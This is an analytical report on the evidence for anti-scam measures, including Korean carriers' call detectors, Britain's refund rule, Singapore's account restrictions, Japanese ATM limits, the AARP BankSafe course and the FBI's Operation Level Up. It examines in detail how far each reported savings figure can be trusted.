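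Nobody has published either share for real scam calls in South Korea. People who stay on the line long enough for the detector to flag the call are probably more likely to pay than people who hang up at once, so $q_0$ could be well above the rate for scam calls in general. KT was also cautious in one respect, because it based the estimate on only 392 of the roughly 1,380 calls it believed were scams. It must have used some other test for the remaining 990 or so, but the news reports don't describe it.

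KT's later figures are higher. Financial News' *Detecting Altered Voices with AI* (2025) reports 91.6 percent accuracy and 71 billion won saved in the first half of 2025. Accuracy had reached 97.2 percent by the fourth quarter, according to Kim. If KT still measured accuracy as it did at launch, the share of wrong alerts among the calls it could verify fell from 9.7 to 2.8 percent. That share doesn't show how many scams the service missed.

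The 97.2 percent figure probably doesn't show how often users get false alarms either. If 97.2 percent of all alerts had been correct, the 3,000 scams KT says it prevented in 2025 would have come with fewer than 100 false alarms in 46.8 million calls. Detectors in published tests have false alarm rates thousands of times higher. A more likely explanation for the high figure is that the calls KT can verify are mostly scams, since police keep a blacklist of fraudsters but there is no comparable list of legitimate callers.

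LG Uplus claims much more. *Real-time on-device vishing detection and anti-deepvoice protection*, a case study from the mobile industry trade association GSMA, credits the company's forged-voice detector with finding over 5,500 "manipulated voice" calls within a month of launch and preventing an estimated 290 billion won in losses. That is about 53 million won per call, so the company seems to have used KT's method with a higher average loss.

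The same case study puts losses to phone scams across South Korea at 642.1 billion won in the first half of 2025, or about 107 billion a month. If the 290 billion covers the same month as the 5,500 calls, LG Uplus would have saved its own customers 2.7 times as much in that month as scammers took from the entire country in an average month. The 5,500 calls could also include harmless synthetic voices, such as automated reminders. GSMA's *Real-time On-device Vishing Detection and Anti-DeepVoice Protection* (2025), which describes the same service, reports 5,500 detections a month and doesn't limit them to forged voices.

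Savings figures are also available for two other South Korean schemes. SBS Star's *SKT and National Police Agency Use AI to Block Voice Phishing* describes work on malicious phone apps by SK Telecom and the police, who say it prevented losses for 643 people in three months. They used the average loss to convert this to 163.8 billion won a year. The Asia Business Daily's *Voice Phishing Information Sharing Blocks 66.3 Billion Won in Damages* reports the savings from a platform that banks use to share information about suspected fraud.

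| Scheme | What it counted | Money reported as saved | Saving per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| KT, first two months | 392 calls | 16 billion won | 41 million won |
| LG Uplus, first month of forged-voice detection | 5,500 calls | 290 billion won | 53 million won |
| SK Telecom and police | 643 people in three months | 163.8 billion won a year | 64 million won |
| Banks' shared platform, nine months | 7,009 suspended accounts | 66.4 billion won | 9.5 million won |

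The first three estimates rise whenever the average loss rises, even if the service catches no more scams. The banks' figure per case is much lower. If it reflects the money in the accounts when the banks suspended them, it is a better guide to what an intervention can save, although one account may hold money from several victims.

National losses show no sign of a large effect. They were 854.5 billion won in 2024 and ran at a rate 50 percent higher in the first half of 2025, while KT and LG Uplus were introducing their services. Losses might have risen even faster without those services. LG Uplus has one figure based on a real comparison. Customers' reports of spam messages fell by about 65 percent in the five months after the company upgraded its filter in February 2025.

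### What Google publishes

Google reports that Android protects people from more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages every month. According to a footnote, this includes every call or message that Android blocked, or flagged to the user as potential spam or a scam. An unwanted sales text therefore counts as much as a call in which a scammer uses a clone of a daughter's voice to ask for bail money. The total doesn't show how many of the 10 billion were malicious, or how many people would have lost money.

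There appear to be no outcome data for the device handshake launched in June 2026. In their announcement, Lynch and colleagues quote the $2.95 billion that Americans reported losing to impostors in 2024, but that figure measures the problem the feature is meant to address. More useful figures would be the number of warnings, the share that were mistaken, and how many people hung up after seeing one.

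### British refunds and payment delays

Britain has better evidence, because an outside evaluator, Frontier Economics, compared actual losses in 2023 with those in the year after the refund rule took effect in October 2024. It used data from 19 payment firms that together handle 95 percent of Faster Payments. Adjusted for the usual summer peak, the value of these scams was about 21 percent lower, a fall of £73 million a year. Losses per £1 million sent fell from £181 to £116.

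The rule took effect at every bank on the same day, so there were no exempt banks to compare against. Frontier Economics instead compared how much each firm improved. The five firms that had been receiving the most stolen money relative to their size cut that rate by 52 to 94 percent, while the five receiving the least cut it by at most 23 percent. This fits with the rule having worked, since the firms with the highest rates now had the most to lose. But firms with unusually bad figures one year often have better ones the next year anyway, so part of the pattern could be chance.

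These results don't show what payment delays achieve by themselves, because banks introduced the delays alongside better monitoring, clearer warnings and specialist fraud teams, and nobody has separated the effects. One firm that added several of these controls, including a system for holding and releasing risky payments, told Frontier Economics that its losses were around 50 percent below its own forecast. That is a weak comparison, because the forecast may have been too pessimistic.

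Victims also got more of their money back, with refunds rising from 54 to 65 percent of the value lost. The payments regulator's dashboard, PSR (2026), gives a higher figure, 88 percent for the 18 months to March 2026, because it leaves out claims the rule does not cover. Vulnerable customers have stronger rights to a refund, but banks identified them in anywhere from 2 to 38 percent of claims, depending on the bank, so an assistant can't assume that the bank has noticed its user needs extra protection.

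### Singapore and Japan

Singapore's losses fell too, by 17.9 percent to S$410.6 million in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, and the number of cases fell by 14.4 percent, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). The restriction orders on victims' bank accounts can't explain much of this, because police had issued only 12 by mid-February, while there were over 2,800 fewer cases. Police also disrupted 47,500 phone lines and 52,200 malicious websites in the first half of the year.

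The orders seem to leave people with money to live on. The Ministry of Home Affairs told parliament that ten of the 12 recipients asked to withdraw money for daily expenses, and that the police approved the requests. With so few orders and no similar victims for comparison, it is impossible to say how much money the orders saved.

Older people in Singapore have benefited much less than others. Their share of victims fell slightly, from 15.0 to 14.4 percent, but their average loss rose from S$35,374 to S$42,347. Multiplying these figures by the number of cases gives total losses of roughly S$103 million, down from S$104 million a year earlier. A family choosing protection for an 81-year-old would overestimate the benefit if it relied on the 17.9 percent fall in national losses.

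The Singapore police also report S$127.1 million in prevented losses and S$97.7 million recovered. The recovered amount is more reliable because it counts money the police froze in the accounts and cryptocurrency wallets of scammers and their helpers, though the victims may not have received it back.

Japan has strict rules but little evidence of what they achieve. Osaka Prefecture's *令和７年 大阪府安全なまちづくり条例一部改正の概要について* (2025) describes an ordinance that since August 2025 has banned people aged 65 and over from using a cash machine while talking on a mobile phone. Since October 2025 it has also required banks to limit certain customers' cash-machine transfers to 100,000 yen a day (about $650). There seem to be no published results for either rule, or for the devices some Japanese councils lend to older residents to warn callers that the call is being recorded. Police and councils can count the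 devices they hand out, but measuring their effect would require comparing households that have one with similar households that don't.

### Bank staff who ask questions

BankSafe, an online course created by AARP, teaches bank employees to spot and stop the financial exploitation of older customers. In a six-month pilot, researchers at Virginia Tech compared trained employees with a group that had not taken the course. AARP says the pilot covered 1,816 employees at 82 banks and credit unions. The trained group saved 16 times as much money in total and 12 times as much per person, according to Virginia Tech's *AARP BankSafe Research Report*.

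A single customer accounts for more than half of the money the trained employees saved. Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works* reports that the untrained group saved $54,384, which puts the trained group's total at around $900,000, and that one customer avoided losing $500,000. Excluding that customer, the trained employees saved about seven times as much in total and five times as much per person. That would still be a large effect, but much less certain than a ratio of 16 suggests.

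Another difficulty is that the employees reported the cases themselves. The course taught them to report exploitation, and they did so at four times the rate of untrained employees, who may have talked some customers out of a payment without recording it. The summaries from AARP and Virginia Tech also don't state whether employees were randomly assigned to the course. If keener employees or better-run branches got the training, they might have done better than the others even without it.

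AARP now estimates that BankSafe has saved $400 million. According to a footnote on the AARP page, the estimate relies partly on the average loss prevented in the pilot, so the $500,000 customer may still be inflating the total.

The pilot does show that staff can catch thefts that checking the caller's identity would miss. In 70 percent of the cases in which employees saved money, the suspected exploiter was a family member. Employees often delayed the transaction or put a hold on the account, and they left notes to alert other branches. If Sharon Brightwell's teller had asked the right question about the $15,000, the caller's instruction to hide its purpose might have become a warning sign.

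### Operation Level Up

The FBI's Operation Level Up finds and contacts people who are being defrauded in cryptocurrency investment scams. Analysts look for likely victims in complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. By the end of 2025 the FBI had notified more than 8,100 people, and 77 percent of them had not known they were being scammed, according to the Senate Aging Committee. The estimated savings exceeded $511 million, or about $63,000 per person. By April 2026 the totals had risen to almost 9,000 people and $562 million, according to the IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests*.

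This operation had no comparison group either, and the savings depend on how much more each victim would have sent. Some victims were preparing to sell their homes or empty their retirement accounts when the FBI called, so they did have more to lose. Agents also referred 80 people to specialists for suicide intervention, a benefit not included in the savings.

The operation works because investment fraud is slow. The scammer spends weeks or months winning the victim's trust and takes money in several payments, so investigators have time to find the victim while most of her savings are still in the bank. A family emergency scam can be over in an hour. In Brightwell's case, the driver had the cash before her family could have filed a complaint.

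Even so, a fast fraud can leave time to intervene after the first payment. Brightwell's callers came back for more money, and Deborah Del Mastro paid in stages. An alert to a relative or the bank after the first payment could have protected the rest of the money, but only if it arrived within minutes or hours. An assistant on the victim's phone is much better placed to send that alert in time than a federal investigator reading complaints.

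### Ranking the evidence

None of these deployments was a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the protection. That matters because people who choose a safety feature may already be more careful than those who don't, and because fraud rises and falls for many other reasons.

Researchers have run such trials on a simpler measure, a telephone warning from a volunteer. Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda (2024) describe two in *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* In the first, volunteers reached 119 people on call lists that the FBI had seized from fraudsters. The volunteers warned some of them about telemarketing fraud and asked the others about television programmes. Within five days, someone rang each person with a fraudulent sales pitch, and those who had heard the warning were significantly less likely to fall for it.

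The second trial tested warnings on 895 past victims, using a mock fraud two or four weeks later. A warning about the same fraud led more people to refuse outright than a warning about a different one, but only the first seemed to lose its effect over time. This suggests that an assistant should repeat specific warnings from time to time. Both trials used sales pitches from strangers, so neither shows whether a warning would work when the caller sounds like the person's daughter.

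Jensen and colleagues studied a written warning that a Danish bank, Spar Nord, sent to customers over 40 in September 2020. They compared fraud among older and younger customers before and after the warning, and looked for a change at the age cutoff. The sample included 247 fraud victims, 149 of whom had fallen for phone scams. The warning had no significant effect. One of the bank's fraud experts found it odd for a bank to tell people to distrust callers who claim to be from the bank.

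The table puts the strongest designs first.

| Measure | Compared with | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' warning calls | A randomly chosen group who heard no warning | Fewer people fell for a staged fraud | The callers posed as salespeople, not relatives |
| Danish bank's message | Younger customers, and the months before | No significant effect | Covers one short message at one bank |
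| BankSafe course | Employees without the training | 12 times as much saved per person | One customer made up over half the money |
| British refund rule | The same banks in 2023 | Scam losses down 21 percent | Other changes may have contributed |
| Singapore's combined measures | The same months of 2025 | Scam losses down 17.9 percent | Nobody can separate the measures |
| Operation Level Up | What victims might have sent | $511 million saved | No comparison group |
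| South Korean carriers' alerts | An assumption that every victim would have paid | Up to 290 billion won saved | Ignores people who would have hung up |

The table ranks measures by how far their results can be trusted, not by which is the best choice for a family. The volunteers' calls have good evidence for a modest benefit, while the device handshake has no outcome data but could stop an attack that the calls might not. The largest savings figures come from the methods at the bottom of the table, where the organisation reporting the savings also chose the assumption used to calculate them.

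### Whether the money moved elsewhere

When one payment method becomes harder to exploit, scammers can direct victims to another. In Britain, losses on transfers abroad, which the refund rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. If the rule caused all of that £39 million increase, the increase would offset more than half of the £73 million fall in losses from domestic scams. Frontier Economics could not estimate how much of the increase the rule caused. The two figures are also not strictly comparable, because one is based on when scams were reported and the other on when they happened.

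Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges grew even more, from around £59 million to £153 million. That growth began in 2023, before the rule. The British total already includes many of these payments, so subtracting them too would count some twice. Most people Frontier Economics interviewed believed that fraudsters were changing tactics and that some fraud had moved.

Police in Singapore still see victims of scammers posing as officials deposit cash at machines or hand over cash and valuables in person, which payment holds cannot stop.

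A bank that counted only cash-machine fraud could overestimate the success of a limit on cash machines, because it would miss increases in other fraud. Two of Osaka's neighbours recorded such increases. Kyoto Prefecture's *令和７年12月末の特殊詐欺認知・検挙等について* reports that refund scams, which typically send the victim to a cash machine, fell from 14 cases in 2024 to 10 in 2025, while scams that the police class as *ore-ore* ("it's me") rose from 62 to 160. The Hyogo Prefectural Police's *令和７年上半期における特殊詐欺等の情勢について* (2025) reports that fraud through internet banking increased in the first half of 2025. Neither set of figures shows that limits on cash machines caused these changes.

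An assistant's record of blocked payments is therefore a poor measure of its success. If it refuses an $8,000 transfer and the user then withdraws $8,000 in cash and gives it to the scammer, the log will still show the money as saved.

### Family emergencies in a cloned voice

No deployment appears to have separately measured calls that imitate a familiar voice. KT's 392 confirmed cases combine blacklist matches with callers posing as police or prosecutors, and the total includes no separate count of fake relatives. LG Uplus counts manipulated voices without reporting whom they imitated. Operation Level Up deals only with investment fraud. The FBI's figure of more than $5 million for distress scams in 2025 measures reported losses, not the effect of any protection.

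Japan's *ore-ore* category is named for callers who pretend to be a son or grandson, but Hyogo's police also use it for callers who pose as police officers, and report that these calls are increasing. Singapore's "fake friend" calls fell significantly in the first half of 2026, but the category doesn't separate cloned voices from human ones. Singapore's police also recorded 391 cases in which scammers wrote to people from a friend's hijacked WhatsApp account, sometimes asking for an emergency loan. Victims typically discovered the fraud when they checked with the account's real owner, which an assistant would do before paying.

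Measuring an assistant's effect on losses to fake family emergencies would take a very large trial, because few people lose money this way in any one year. Suppose 1 customer in 10,000 does, and an assistant would halve that number. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need to follow about 470,000 customers with the assistant and 470,000 without it for a year. Few organisations other than a large phone company, a bank or a maker of phone software could do this. They could do it fairly by switching the assistant on for a randomly chosen half of their customers first and for the rest a year later.
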